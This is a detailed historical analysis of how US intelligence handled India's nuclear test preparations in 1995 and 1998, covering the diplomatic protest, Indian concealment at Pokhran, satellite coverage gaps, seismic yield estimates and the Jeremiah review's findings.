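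On 15 December the New York Times published Weiner's story. According to Burr, Weiner had followed up a lead from a proliferation expert outside government, but many Indian journalists and politicians believed that the US government had planted the story. American officials had feared that publicity would make it very difficult for Rao to back down, and Indian newspapers did urge him to defy Washington. The department also drafted a request to China to restrain Pakistan, which might respond to the news with nuclear steps of its own.

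The leak may also have helped by forcing the Indian government to take a public position. An Indian embassy spokesman said that outsiders had "absurdly misinterpreted" army exercises. The Independent's *Indian minister denies N-test plans* reported that the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, then called the reports baseless and said India had no plan to test. Fair, relying on Perkovich, writes that Washington took this denial seriously. Rao's government presumably knew that American satellites would detect further preparations, and testing after denying any plan to do so would have badly damaged its credibility.

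President Bill Clinton also telephoned Rao, who told him that India would act "responsibly". Burr dates the call to mid-December. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* dates it to 21 December, after the denial, and reports that the test was planned for 19 December. If both dates are right, Clinton called two days after the planned test date, and any credit for stopping the test belongs to Wisner's visit, the other governments' approaches or the leak.

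### Rao's successor

By January the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research had reached a firmer view. In *Intsum*, a summary for the Secretary of State, Ghitelman (1996) traced the preparations back to November and judged that Rao could withstand pressure from the BJP and the nuclear scientists. He wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

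Ghitelman was right, and Rao left office that spring without testing. The forecast was easier to make on 24 January than in early December, because by late January India had denied any plan to test and weeks had passed without a test. The officials who briefed Congress on 15 December deserve at least as much credit, because they reached a similar view with much less evidence.

But the forecast was about one man, so it no longer applied once he lost power. The BJP won the most seats in the elections of April and May 1996, and its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, became prime minister before he knew whether he had a majority. One of his first acts was to give the scientists permission to test. He then withdrew that permission until parliament had voted on his government, because if he lost, his successor would have to deal with the consequences. He lost the vote after twelve days in power.

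American intelligence reportedly detected more activity at Pokhran that spring, and the Clinton administration again urged India not to test. According to Perkovich, whose account Fair repeats, the scientists had already placed at least one nuclear device in a shaft. American intelligence apparently missed this step, the most important one. Yet even this step did not lead to a test, so an analyst who had seen it and reasonably predicted an explosion would have been wrong.

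On 12 August 1996 Wisner met Vajpayee, now in opposition, to discuss the test ban treaty. Vajpayee asked, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy told Washington that he and the BJP would favour a test, and that American arguments would not change their minds. This was excellent strategic warning, and it came directly from Vajpayee, but it gave no indication of timing, and he was not then in a position to order a test.

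Other officials saw reasons for optimism. In July Caroline Russell of the arms control agency had passed on the view of experts at Lawrence Livermore that the pressure to test came from politicians. The experts thought India's scientists knew how inadequate their capability was and did not want to risk a failure. But according to Fair's history, the scientists asked one prime minister after another for permission to test. In November Russell welcomed a statement by Raja Ramanna, who had helped lead the 1974 test, that India's existing capability did not need testing.

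### Did the protest stop a test?

After India finally tested in May 1998, Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the agencies' performance. Jeremiah told reporters that the United States had probably suffered a little from revealing in 1995 what it could see. But he thought the disclosure had "probably averted a test", and argued that intelligence is worth having only if a government uses it.

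Some of the evidence supports him. Rao had authorised the preparations, and no test followed the protest. Richelson of the National Security Archive also attributes India's retreat in 1995 to American pressure.

His colleague Burr is less sure that there was a test to avert. In Burr's account, Rao was never going to go ahead with a test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. The Indian journalist Shekhar Gupta goes further in a 2006 column, republished by ThePrint as *Pokhran anniversary*. He writes that Rao had commissioned studies of the political and economic consequences of a test and had decided against one long before Washington became alarmed. He adds that the scientists did not yet have a hydrogen bomb ready to test.

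In a companion column in ThePrint, Gupta speculates that Rao may have staged the whole episode so that he could appear to give in to the Americans and gain two more years for his scientists. This fits badly with Gupta's other column, where he writes that Indian preparations were too slight for satellites to detect anything substantive. The commercial pictures also suggest that there was more to see. Still, Rao told Gupta in 2004 that the decision whether to test had been his own.

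Indian prime ministers could change their minds without American prompting. In 1982 or 1983 Indira Gandhi tentatively approved a test and withdrew her approval within 24 hours, and Fair found no evidence that Washington knew about it. Rao, too, could work out the likely sanctions without a visit from Wisner. The visit proved that the Americans were watching and showed that they cared enough to send an ambassador back with a secret photograph. That may have persuaded a hesitant leader not to test, but Jeremiah's "probably" is stronger than the evidence allows.

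### What the photograph cost

Wisner tried to limit the damage. When the Indians wanted to keep the photographs, he clutched them and said they were part of his body, according to an account by the writer Vinay Sitapati quoted in Live History India. But someone who knows the site can tell from a short look how sharp the pictures are and which objects revealed the work. Clark (2021) argues in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that the protest gave India an excellent understanding of the "keys" that American analysts used to recognise test preparations. Indian engineers hid those signs in 1998.

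India learned from more than Wisner's photograph. The Washington Post reported on 16 December that American satellites had detected the work on the shaft and the possible instruments. Rao's government would have known from even a protest without evidence that something at Pokhran had given away its preparations. Nobody can say how much of India's later skill at concealment came from the photograph and how much from the newspapers.

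The details that make a protest convincing are often the ones an intelligence service most wants to protect. Gupta and Pabian suggest that a diplomat could instead show a government commercial satellite pictures, which then cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each and would not expose any secret source. At Pokhran, such pictures could have shown the fences and vehicle tracks but not the cables. India would have learned less from them, but it could also have dismissed them more easily, since army exercises would produce the same fences and tracks.

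Whether to use an indicator therefore depends on what it can achieve now compared with later. Suppose the protest had a 20 per cent chance of stopping a test that India would otherwise have carried out, but reduced the chance of detecting the next attempt from 100 to 50 per cent. If detection gave Washington a 10 per cent chance of stopping that next attempt, protesting would lower the chance of preventing it by 5 percentage points, less than the 20 points gained now.

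Jeremiah said he did not think better intelligence could have averted the 1998 tests, which suggests that the later loss was even smaller. Earlier notice would still have helped in preparing a response, above all towards Pakistan, which tested its own weapons later that month. But Fair finds that the United States had never planned for what to do after an Indian test, and without a plan a few days' notice would have helped less.

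Using the photograph looks like the right decision, even though nobody in December 1995 could know how little a warning would achieve in 1998, and other governments that might want to test could read the same newspapers. The avoidable mistake was continuing to rely so heavily on satellite pictures afterwards. Jeremiah said that once a service has disclosed some indicators, it has to look for others, and Clark thinks analysts should have seen the danger.

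## Coping with concealment: India's preparations in 1998

India exploded three nuclear devices at Pokhran on the afternoon of 11 May 1998, and senior American officials learned of it from television. Strobe Talbott recalls in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004) that when he telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details, the deputy director had not yet heard the news. Pike noted in *A Major Intelligence Failure* (1998) that the national security adviser still had no independent confirmation that afternoon.

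At a press conference on 2 June, a reporter asked David Jeremiah how far American failure and Indian success each explained why US intelligence had missed India's preparations. "About equal", he replied, according to the transcript from the Federation of American Scientists (1998). India succeeded partly through camouflage, but at least as much because few people knew of the decision and they acted on it quickly.

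### From the order to the explosions

The fullest chronology is Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), which relies in part on the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa. Atal Bihari Vajpayee took office on 19 March. The next day, without committing to a test, he told Abdul Kalam, head of India's defence research organisation, and Rajagopala Chidambaram, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, to be ready for one. Work began at once. Vajpayee's coalition won a vote of confidence on 28 March, and on 9 April he asked how long it would take to prepare a test. Kalam said 30 days. The scientists proposed 11 May, and Vajpayee agreed.

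Preparations began about three weeks before there was a decision for intelligence agencies to detect, and the decision came only a month before the explosions. Prasannan, in *Secret?*, lists the short time between the decision and the explosions among the reasons the secret held.

P. K. Iyengar, a former chairman of the commission, guessed in Outlook India's *Omerta Code* that fewer than 20 people knew. He must have meant the decision itself, because many more people were involved in the preparations. K. Santhanam, the defence scientist in charge of preparing the site, told IANS in *Games bomb makers played to keep the tests a top secret* (2008) that 100 to 120 scientists and nearly 1,000 army engineers went to Pokhran. Most of the specialists did not know what the others were doing.

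Even senior ministers learned of the plan late. Vajpayee's private secretary, Shakti Sinha, writes in ThePrint's *Pokhran anniv* that three of them, including the defence minister, George Fernandes, were told a few days before the test, and the three service chiefs after that. The Nuclear Weapon Archive places Fernandes outside the inner circle altogether. Both accounts may be roughly right if Fernandes had no part in the decision and found out at the last moment.

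The CIA needed an informant to learn of the decision, but it had recruited nobody who knew India's nuclear intentions, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998).

The scientists told their families and colleagues as little as possible. One said he was going on holiday to Delhi, where it was 40 degrees. Anil Kakodkar, who ran the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, told his wife that there were no telephones near where he was staying. The Quint reports that four trucks with minimal security carried the devices from the centre in Mumbai to Pokhran, starting on 1 May. This is plausible, since a large convoy would have attracted attention, but the article was publicising a film and nothing else here supports its account.

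On 10 May the crews began lowering the devices into their shafts. Engineers sealed the shaft holding the smallest device at 8.30 in the evening. They finished sealing in the hydrogen bomb at four the next morning and an ordinary fission bomb at 7.30, an hour and a half before the test was planned. Strong winds then delayed the test until 3.44 in the afternoon. Two days later India announced that it had exploded two more devices, both very small. It had prepared a sixth but did not use it.

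### Hiding the work

Most of what outsiders know about the camouflage comes from Indians who took part and were recalling a success years later. Americans have confirmed it only in general terms. Jeremiah said the Indians had taken pains to avoid the signs they had learned about in 1995, but he did not list their methods.

Colonel Gopal Kaushik commanded the 58 Engineer Regiment, the army unit that prepared the site. He told Kumar (2018) that his men worked at night and returned their equipment to its usual place before morning. An analyst comparing two daytime pictures would see the machines in the same positions and might conclude that nobody had used them. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the engineers also shaped heaps of sand to look like natural dunes and replaced the vegetation over buried cables. Those cables had puzzled American officials in December 1995.

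Groundwater was a less obvious problem. It collected in an old shaft, and Kaushik's men had to pump it out every day. Wet sand is darker than dry sand, so pouring the water out beside the shaft would have left a visible stain. They buried pipes to carry it to distant dunes. Kaushik is the only source for this, but it is an unlikely detail to invent.

The most useful trick was a faster way to fill the shafts, because filling them is the best sign that a test is close. Kaushik's men could not simply drop sand down a shaft, because it might crush the device at the bottom. In January 1998 they tried lowering sandbags in a cage, but each bag took about a minute, and the 6,000 bags they needed would have taken about five days of continuous work. Kaushik believed that half a day's work had been enough for satellites to detect in 1995–96. So the engineers set six sand-filled metal pipes across the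 entrance to the chamber that held the device. The pipes took the impact, which let the crew pour sand in from the top. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's timings, they sealed all three shafts in well under a day.

India also had a head start. Sinking a deep shaft is slow and hard to hide, but army engineers had dug some of the shafts in the early 1980s, so by 1998 those shafts had been part of the landscape for more than a decade.

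Camouflage netting over the mouth of one shaft, shown in a photograph published after the tests, could have drawn attention to India's preparations. The Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that if this was one of the old shafts, satellites had presumably been able to see it uncovered for almost two decades. The netting would then have been a visible change. New concealment at a known test site is a reasonable indicator of preparations, but an analyst has to know what the site looked like before to recognize it.

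### Gaps in satellite coverage

An imaging satellite in low orbit circles the Earth almost 15 times a day. The Earth turns beneath it during each circuit, so its next track at Pokhran's latitude is about 2,400 kilometres further west. It may be able to photograph the same place on two circuits in a row, but that place is then out of view for hours, until the Earth's rotation brings it under the other side of the orbit. Anyone who knows the orbit can calculate the times of the passes in advance.

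Amateurs had tracked American spy satellites for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches, so the satellites' orbits were publicly known. A week after the first explosions, Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used published orbits to work out when five of them could have seen Pokhran between 6 and 11 May. Three were KH-11s, which take pictures in visible and infrared light, and two were Lacrosses, which use radar. Thomson counted a pass only if a KH-11 rose at least 10 degrees above the horizon, or a Lacrosse at least 30. He also assumed that India would need at least three hours unobserved to do anything significant.

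Thomson's table shows about 14 satellite passes a day, but they came in bunches, usually with two long gaps a day that lasted from a little over three hours to almost eight. On 11 May a KH-11 passed over at 1.51 pm Indian time, and the devices exploded at 3.44 pm. The next satellite, a Lacrosse, arrived at 6.15 pm. Thomson thought the two and a half hours after the explosions gave India time for some hasty tidying up.

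The fact that the test fell in a long gap between satellite passes is weak evidence of precise planning. The long gaps add up to about half of the period in Thomson's table, so a test at a random moment would have had roughly an even chance of falling in one. The test was also originally planned for nine in the morning, not 3.44. Nine was in a gap too, but only by an hour. While the crews waited for the wind to drop, satellites passed over the finished site six times in daylight. Geospatial World's *Pokharan ’98*, a compilation of press accounts, reports that one of them photographed preparations about six hours before the test, when the analysts who might have raised the alarm were asleep. This fits Thomson's table, which lists a KH-11 overhead at 9.55.

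The table also does not fully fit the Indian accounts. Santhanam said that his team avoided any movement during "satellite hours" and normally worked at night, when he put the chances of detection at "zero". But the long gaps between passes mostly fell in the early morning and the afternoon. Satellites usually made seven or more passes between dusk and about four in the morning. Darkness prevents ordinary photography, but radar still works and infrared sensors detect heat. On the night of 10 May, while the crews were lowering and sealing the devices, there were eight passes, three of them by radar satellites.

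Thomson also quotes an Associated Press report that George Tenet told lawmakers India had deliberately picked a season of frequent sandstorms. Dust would have hampered the KH-11s but not the Lacrosses, whose radar can penetrate it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive instead attributes the date to scheduling. India's president, who did not know about the tests, was due to be abroad from 26 April to 10 May, and a test during the trip would have embarrassed him. Chidambaram's daughter was getting married on 27 April, and his absence would have raised suspicion. The scientists chose 11 May because it was the first practical day.

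Geospatial World reports, without naming a source, that the United States photographed Pokhran only once every six to 24 hours before the tests. If that is right, the satellites took pictures on one to four of their 14 or so daily passes, and American choices about where to point the cameras left much longer gaps than the orbits did. At that rate, five days of filling a shaft would have appeared in five to 20 pictures, but a single night's work might have appeared in two or three, or in none.

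At the time, the Indian space scientist U. R. Rao similarly told The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) that the fundamental thing was secrecy and as little activity as possible at the site. Limiting activity helped more than knowing the satellites' timetable, though that was useful too.

Americans detected Pakistan's preparations with the same satellites later that month, when they were watching for a test. On 27 May American officials reported that Pakistani crews were pouring cement into a test shaft, and they predicted a test within hours. Pakistan tested the next day. The comparison overstates the satellites' ability, because everyone expected Pakistan to test after India had. Still, it suggests that satellites could detect the sealing of a shaft in 1998, and that India's concealment depended on the Americans not watching constantly.

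### How much of it was deception

The difference between denial, such as burying a cable, and deception matters to an analyst because the remedies differ. Collecting more intelligence, or a different kind, helps against denial, but more pictures of a convincing fake only make the analyst surer of the wrong conclusion.

Some deception certainly took place on the ground. The scientists wore army uniforms and used false names, and Santhanam remembered that Kalam at first stared blankly when addressed as "Colonel Prithviraj". The uniforms had to fool local informers as well as satellites. The disguise was imperfect. According to Aviation & Defence Universe's *SHAKTI 98*, Kalam kept his long hair, and the scientists wore sports shoes because they could not get used to army boots. Kaushik says that his men also put up decoy guard posts and regularly played cricket so that Pokhran would look like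 a bored garrison.

Indian officials also gave false assurances. Clark reports that Indian diplomats told their American counterparts there would be no surprise tests. After the explosions, American officials complained that India had misled them in some 20 high-level contacts. But Jeremiah said there was some evidence that not all of India's leaders knew what was going on, so some of those who reassured the Americans may have believed what they said. Restricting a secret to a few people not only limits leaks but also lets officials who don't know it deny it convincingly.

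The most ambitious claim is that India drew American satellites away from Pokhran with a decoy at Chandipur, a missile range on its east coast. In Clark's account, India prepared to launch a Trishul, a small anti-aircraft missile, but brought in extra equipment to suggest a launch of the Agni, a much larger missile that interested the Americans. Clark treats this as the final step of an elaborate plan. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about the claim, he said he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report".

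Jeremiah is the more reliable source here. Clark cites an article that the Indian Express published four days after the first tests, along with reporting in the New York Times. Geospatial World gives the same account in more detail, but it compiles press reports from the time, so it adds little independent support. Jeremiah's team had reviewed the intelligence on the area and could presumably find out where the satellites had been pointing. He might have wanted to spare the agencies embarrassment, but he had just embarrassed them by conceding that India's concealment was effective.

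It is also doubtful that activity at Chandipur drew satellites away from Pokhran. The sites are more than 1,600 kilometres apart, and with about 14 passes a day the United States could have photographed both. A diversion could more plausibly have taken up analysts' time, since only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task, but none of the accounts shows that this happened.

India's public statements don't look like part of a disciplined deception plan either. A government trying to lull Washington would have asked its defence minister to keep quiet, but on 4 May, a week before the test, Fernandes said publicly that India should consider using its option to make nuclear weapons.

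| Measure | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working at night, with equipment back in place by day | Mostly denial | Participants' recollections in Kumar and IANS |
| Netting over a shaft | Denial | Photograph described by the Nuclear Weapon Archive |
| Buried drainage pipes | Denial | Kaushik alone, in Kumar |
| Moving the devices in four lightly guarded trucks | Denial | The Quint alone |
| Uniforms and false names | Deception | Santhanam, in IANS; retold elsewhere |
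| Cricket and decoy posts | Deception | Kaushik alone, in Kumar |
| Assurances that India would not test | Deception, if the speaker knew | Clark and complaints by American officials |
| A Trishul launch disguised as an Agni launch | Deception | 1998 press reports; Jeremiah doubted it |

Jeremiah explained that there had been activity at Pokhran throughout the 1990s, so analysts had to decide whether the last few days were unusual. India had not arranged this earlier activity as cover, but it also helped conceal the preparations, because an observer who has seen trucks come and go for years without a test has good reason to discount a few more.

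### What the seismometers recorded

Concealment ended with the first explosion, which seismic stations abroad recorded and placed within three kilometres of India's 1974 test. According to Gertz's *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, American officials said their agencies learned of the explosion from these recordings. That may be true of the agencies' technical staff, but Talbott and the CIA's deputy director did not hear of the test until CNN reported it.

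Measuring the explosions was harder than locating them. India claimed about 43 kilotons for the hydrogen bomb, 12 for the fission bomb and 0.2 for the third device, or about 55 in all. It had fired all three at once, so instruments abroad could measure only the total. Burr notes that Western estimates of that total were mostly between 10 and 15 kilotons.

The gap is wide, but seismic estimates of yield are rough. As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude of the signal by about 0.75. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the magnitude as 5.0, plus or minus 0.4, and an error of 0.4 changes the estimated yield by a factor of more than three. The estimate also depends on the local rock, because some rock transmits the shock better.

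American analysts also had seismic data, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. *India May Test Again Because H-Bomb Failed, U.S. Believes* (Hibbs, 1998) reported that specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had spent months studying this evidence. They concluded that the hydrogen bomb's second stage, which a fission explosion is meant to ignite, had failed. Indian officials replied that they had put less fuel in that stage to protect a nearby village.

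Chidambaram has not changed the position he took in *The May 1998 Pokhran tests* (2008), that all five tests were fully successful and the hydrogen bomb yielded 45 kilotons. But The Wire reports that Iyengar and Santhanam disputed the official results. Santhanam's dissent is hard to dismiss because he prepared the test site and had good reason to want the tests remembered as a success. The official yield is probably too high, though nobody outside India can say by how much.

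India said it set off two more explosions on 13 May, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, but no seismic station outside India registered either. By the same rule of thumb, if 12 kilotons produced a magnitude between 4.7 and 5.0, then a combined 0.8 kilotons in similar rock should have produced about 4. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was also smaller than a kiloton, and stations around the world recorded it at roughly that magnitude. Either the Indian explosions were much smaller than announced or loose sand muffled them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that each was less than 0.1 kilotons.

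Both sets of tests entered the American argument over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had sent to the Senate the previous September. A Senate aide told Gertz that the satellites' failure to detect three tests cast doubt on whether anyone could verify the treaty. The aide was confusing verification with warning. Verifying a test ban means establishing that an explosion has happened, which seismic stations did on 11 May. The tests on 13 May supported the aide's side much better, because India had announced two explosions that no foreign instrument could confirm. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, had written on 6 May against paying for the international monitoring network meant to detect such tests.

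### What would fail now

Timing work to avoid satellite passes would be much harder today. Planet, an American company, photographs almost all of the Earth's land about once a day, in enough detail to show new tracks and earthworks. Other companies sell pictures that show objects about 30 centimetres across, and several operate radar satellites that work at night and through dust. If all these satellites together made 50 passes a day over a site, at random times, the chance of none falling in a given four-hour window would be about one in 4,000. In May 1998, four-hour gaps without a pass occurred about twice a day.

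Returning the machines to their parking places would also work less well. Analysts can compare two radar images taken from nearly the same position and detect small disturbances to the ground that happened between them, including vehicle tracks. Frequent images give analysts a record of what is normal at a site, so they would be more likely to notice netting over an old shaft. But, as in 1998, someone has to order the detailed images and look at them.

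Other parts of the method would probably still work. A state could dig its shafts years in advance, fill them in one night and bury its cables. Limiting knowledge of the decision to 20 people would be as effective as before, because more satellites would not reveal it. Moving 100 scientists secretly might be harder, because phones now record their owners' locations and people can notice when a phone suddenly goes silent.

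An explosion of 10 kilotons or more is almost impossible to hide. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, but the organisation set up to monitor it runs about 300 stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Very small explosions are harder to detect. In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its tests to defeat seismic monitoring. Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and said it could detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. The yields India announced for its tests of 13 May 1998, 500 tons and 300 tons, were around or below that limit.

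## Judging intentions: why India was not expected to test in 1998

On 13 April 1998, CIA analysts finished a secret paper on the problems facing India's new government. They barely mentioned nuclear weapons but, according to the National Security Archive, suggested on page 8 that a decision to change India's nuclear policy was not imminent. Vajpayee had agreed four days earlier to test on 11 May.

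The paper came from the CIA's regional office for South Asia, whose analysts were judging what Vajpayee's government wanted. His party had published its nuclear policy before the election, so camouflage at Pokhran doesn't explain the paper's mistake.

### A public promise

The BJP's manifesto committed the party to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", which means bringing them into military service. In March the new coalition government announced that it would re-evaluate nuclear policy and exercise the same option, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998). The announcement was stronger evidence than the manifesto because it showed that the pledge had survived the formation of a coalition of 14 parties.

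The wording still let the government spend years re-evaluating, or bring weapons into service without testing them, since India had probably been making components for several years. Best adds that every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option, and that Vajpayee, a former foreign minister, counted as a moderate within the BJP.

Vajpayee's record pointed more clearly to a test. During his 13 days in power in 1996, he had given the scientists permission to test, and had held back only because he might lose a vote in parliament. It isn't clear whether Washington knew about that permission at the time. But it did know that he had asked the American ambassador in August 1996 what would happen if India started testing, and that the embassy thought he favoured a test. In March 1998 he won his vote in parliament, which removed his earlier reason for holding back.

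Pakistan had also warned Washington. On 2 April its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to President Clinton that he believed India was pressing ahead with its nuclear policy (Diamond, *India able to evade satellites*, 1998). Later that month Sharif told Karl Inderfurth, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, that a BJP government was likely to be more "aggressive", as Inderfurth recalled in an oral history for ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

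When a reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistani claims to have warned of a test, he replied, "Since about 1974, I think." Warnings repeated that often carry little information. Sharif's letter also came a week before Vajpayee fixed the date, so it can't have reported that decision. Still, Indian scientists had been preparing for two weeks by then, and asking the Pakistanis what they had seen would have taken little effort.

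### Reasons to expect restraint

Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, raised the subject directly with India in New Delhi on 14 April, and the US national security adviser, Samuel Berger, did so later in Washington. Indian leaders replied that they were unlikely to do anything hasty and that a full review of national security policy was under way. Inderfurth, who travelled with Richardson, remembered "good meetings". After the tests, the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, accused India of "a campaign of duplicity".

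These assurances deserved almost no weight, because officials would have given them whether they were hiding a test, had nothing to hide, or had been left out of the secret. Hearing the same assurance from twenty officials would add little for the same reason. Clark goes further and argues that analysts should respond to such an assurance by looking for evidence of the opposite. It's sensible to look, but if analysts treated every denial as a sign of guilt, an innocent government would have no way to reassure them.

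The promised policy review was more persuasive because it implied a timetable. India had said it would set up a National Security Council, and Jeremiah thought this had eased American concern. An analyst could reasonably have expected a new government to finish its review before doing anything drastic. But Vajpayee lost little by promising a review and testing before it was finished.

India had a real economic reason not to test. American law required sanctions for a test, and Clinton imposed them on 13 May, two days after the first tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*.

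Specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a low opinion of India's nuclear capability, which was another reason to expect restraint. Burr writes that this view was influential and contributed to the surprise in 1998. Later doubts about India's hydrogen bomb suggest the specialists were partly right, but a scientist who doubts a design has a good reason to test it.

Finally, India had prepared for tests before without carrying them out, so anyone who predicted a test each time would have been wrong. After the preparations of 1995 and spring 1996, satellites photographed more in October 1996, and the Wisconsin Project reports that India had cleared the site by mid-December. Richelson of the National Security Archive suggests that India's retreat in 1995 may have helped convince American analysts that the BJP would not test either. If so, they were judging Vajpayee by what Rao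 had done, even though Vajpayee had tried to test at his first opportunity.

### Adding up the evidence

India had gone 24 years since its only test, so a crude starting estimate is a 4 per cent chance of a test in any one year. Suppose a government planning a test would certainly have kept the pledge in its programme, and one without such a plan would have kept it one time in three. The estimate then rises to 11 per cent. Suppose also that a leader who meant to test was five times as likely to ask the ambassador Vajpayee's question as one who did not. That raises the estimate to 38 per cent, and the Indian assurances barely lower it.

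These inputs are guesses. The pledge and the question also overlap, because both reflect the convictions of the same party, so 38 per cent is too high. With a more cautious figure of 20 per cent for the year, "not imminent" would have been the most likely answer in April. The weakness of the CIA paper was that it contained almost nothing about what might lead Vajpayee to test, how quickly he could do it or what signs to look for.

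This mattered because the agencies' expectations affected how closely they watched. Best reports that they examined activity at Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Officials told Diamond that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert the night before the test. Because the agencies weren't looking very hard, they were unlikely to find anything that would change their minds.

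### Jeremiah's ten days

CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* reports that Tenet announced an inquiry on 12 May, the day after the first explosions, and gave Jeremiah ten days to report. India tested again on 13 May. Jeremiah had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American armed forces. On 2 June the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed his findings in a closed hearing, and he described some of them to reporters at CIA headquarters. The committee's *Committee Activities* (1999) records that Tenet supplied an unclassified summary of the recommendations on 22 June.

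The report is still classified. Outsiders know it from that summary, from remarks by people who had read it and mainly from the press conference, whose transcript the CIA (1998) released. Jeremiah warned reporters that secrecy would distort the balance of what he could tell them. He couldn't say much about particular sources or what the satellites had photographed, so the public version is mostly about attitudes and organisation. The classified version may give the causes quite different weight.

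Jeremiah's "bottom line" was that both intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". He gave two examples of this mirror-imaging. Western politicians often drop campaign promises once they see how hard the job is, so Americans expected the BJP to do the same. They also couldn't see why any government would give up economic benefits for a test it didn't seem to need. Jeremiah thought the BJP had been "dead serious". Its leaders remembered lasting only 13 days in office in 1996 and wanted to act before they lost power again.

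He also found problems with resources and management. The agencies collected information on every aspect of "rogue states", and even important subjects in other countries, such as India's nuclear programme, competed poorly for resources. The agencies gathered more than they could read, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Human sources were "seriously limited" around the world. Only the director and deputy director of central intelligence had the authority to make the separate agencies follow the director's priorities.

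Jeremiah recommended that analysts consult outside experts more systematically, especially at turning points such as the BJP's election, and test explanations that contradicted their own. He wanted satellites and other means of collection to be divided more evenly between rogue states and nuclear weapons programmes in any country. He said analysts needed more training and better tools to process the material collected. He also wanted a manager with authority over all the agencies, and for satellites, intercepts and human sources to work as a single system, so that a hint from one could direct the others.

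### Was it mirror-imaging?

The diagnosis fits but is too simple, because the error extended beyond the US government. Jeremiah said that several other nations he had talked to hadn't expected a test either. Best also quotes Marshall Bouton, an American scholar of India, who predicted in Foreign Affairs that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise Pakistan by curtailing Kashmir's autonomy "or the United States by going openly nuclear".

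Bouton was right about Kashmir, whose autonomy Vajpayee's government left alone. Coalition governments in India do drop promises, so it was reasonable to expect this one to do the same. But while changing Kashmir's status would have needed support from parties that opposed the change, a nuclear test needed no vote in parliament, was likely to be popular, and could go ahead without most ministers knowing. Analysts would have done better to ask which promises the BJP could carry out without its partners' help.

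The argument from sanctions had also led to a correct prediction in January 1996, when the State Department's analyst judged that Rao would not test, partly because Rao wanted to avoid sanctions and continue opening the economy. Sanctions would have cost India about as much in 1998, but a different prime minister was making the decision.

Best argues more broadly that analysts tend to dismiss actions that look irrational to them. His examples include Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The pattern is real, but in every example the analysts were surprised. Nobody holds an inquiry when analysts correctly assume that a leader won't do something foolish, so we can't tell from his list how often that assumption fails, and it worked well enough with Rao.

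A test made sense from Vajpayee's point of view. In a letter to Clinton, quoted by South Asian Voices, he cited a "deteriorating security environment" and the threat from a nuclear-armed China. This may not have been his main reason, since China had been a nuclear power for more than thirty years. But the political case for hurrying was strong. Waiting would not spare India sanctions, and a fragile government might not get another chance to test. Vajpayee's coalition lost a confidence motion by a single vote in April 1999.

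Best also mentions a suspicion that American intelligence officers were biased in India's favour because some of their wartime predecessors had supported Indian independence. He gives no evidence that this affected anyone in 1998, when few if any of the wartime officers can still have been working, and Jeremiah's explanation does not depend on such a bias.

Jeremiah's remedies for mirror-imaging might not have helped much. Bouton was the kind of outside expert he wanted the agencies to consult. Jeremiah also admitted that some CIA analysts would insist they had already looked at the evidence from a contrary point of view and reached the same answer as in the previous decade. His review found "sporadic evidence" that some people had seen things differently, but he gave no details, so we can't tell whether anyone had predicted a test.

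The most useful proposal was to bring in fresh expertise at turning points such as a change of government. The agencies based their confidence that India would not test on the behaviour of particular prime ministers, so they should have dropped that confidence when a new one took office. A rule requiring a review at that point would have made them reconsider in March, when Vajpayee had told his scientists to get ready but had not yet set a date.

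Tenet drew a different lesson in his memoirs, writing that intentions are sometimes not secret but "out there for all to see and hear" (Krishnaswami, *CIA 'failed' to detect Indian nuke tests in 1998*, 2007). The BJP's manifesto was public, but so were India's assurances, which suggested it would not test. When public statements conflict, analysts need a reason to believe one over another. In this case they had reason to believe the manifesto, because the BJP had made its promise to voters who might punish it for breaking its word, while the assurances went to foreigners it had a motive to mislead.

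### What ten analysts found afterwards

Jeremiah's team had ten analysts and three support staff spend about five days reviewing everything they could find on the areas concerned. Looking back, he said, one could "begin to piece together things" that might have led to the conclusion that something might be going on.

This is a very cautious claim, given that the team knew India had tested, where and on what day, and could work backwards from the explosions. The team also had 50 days of analyst time (ten people for five days), whereas a single analyst working full time would have had about 37 working days between Vajpayee's taking office and the test, and would not have known which pictures mattered. If the team could still say only that something might have been going on, the physical evidence was probably weak.

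Years of similar activity at Pokhran had made any signs of preparation hard to recognise. A fairer test would have been to mix the pictures from April and May 1998 with pictures from quiet periods and ask analysts who didn't know the dates to pick out the ones showing preparations. If they couldn't, more staff would not have produced a warning from those pictures. If any such test took place, its results are not public.

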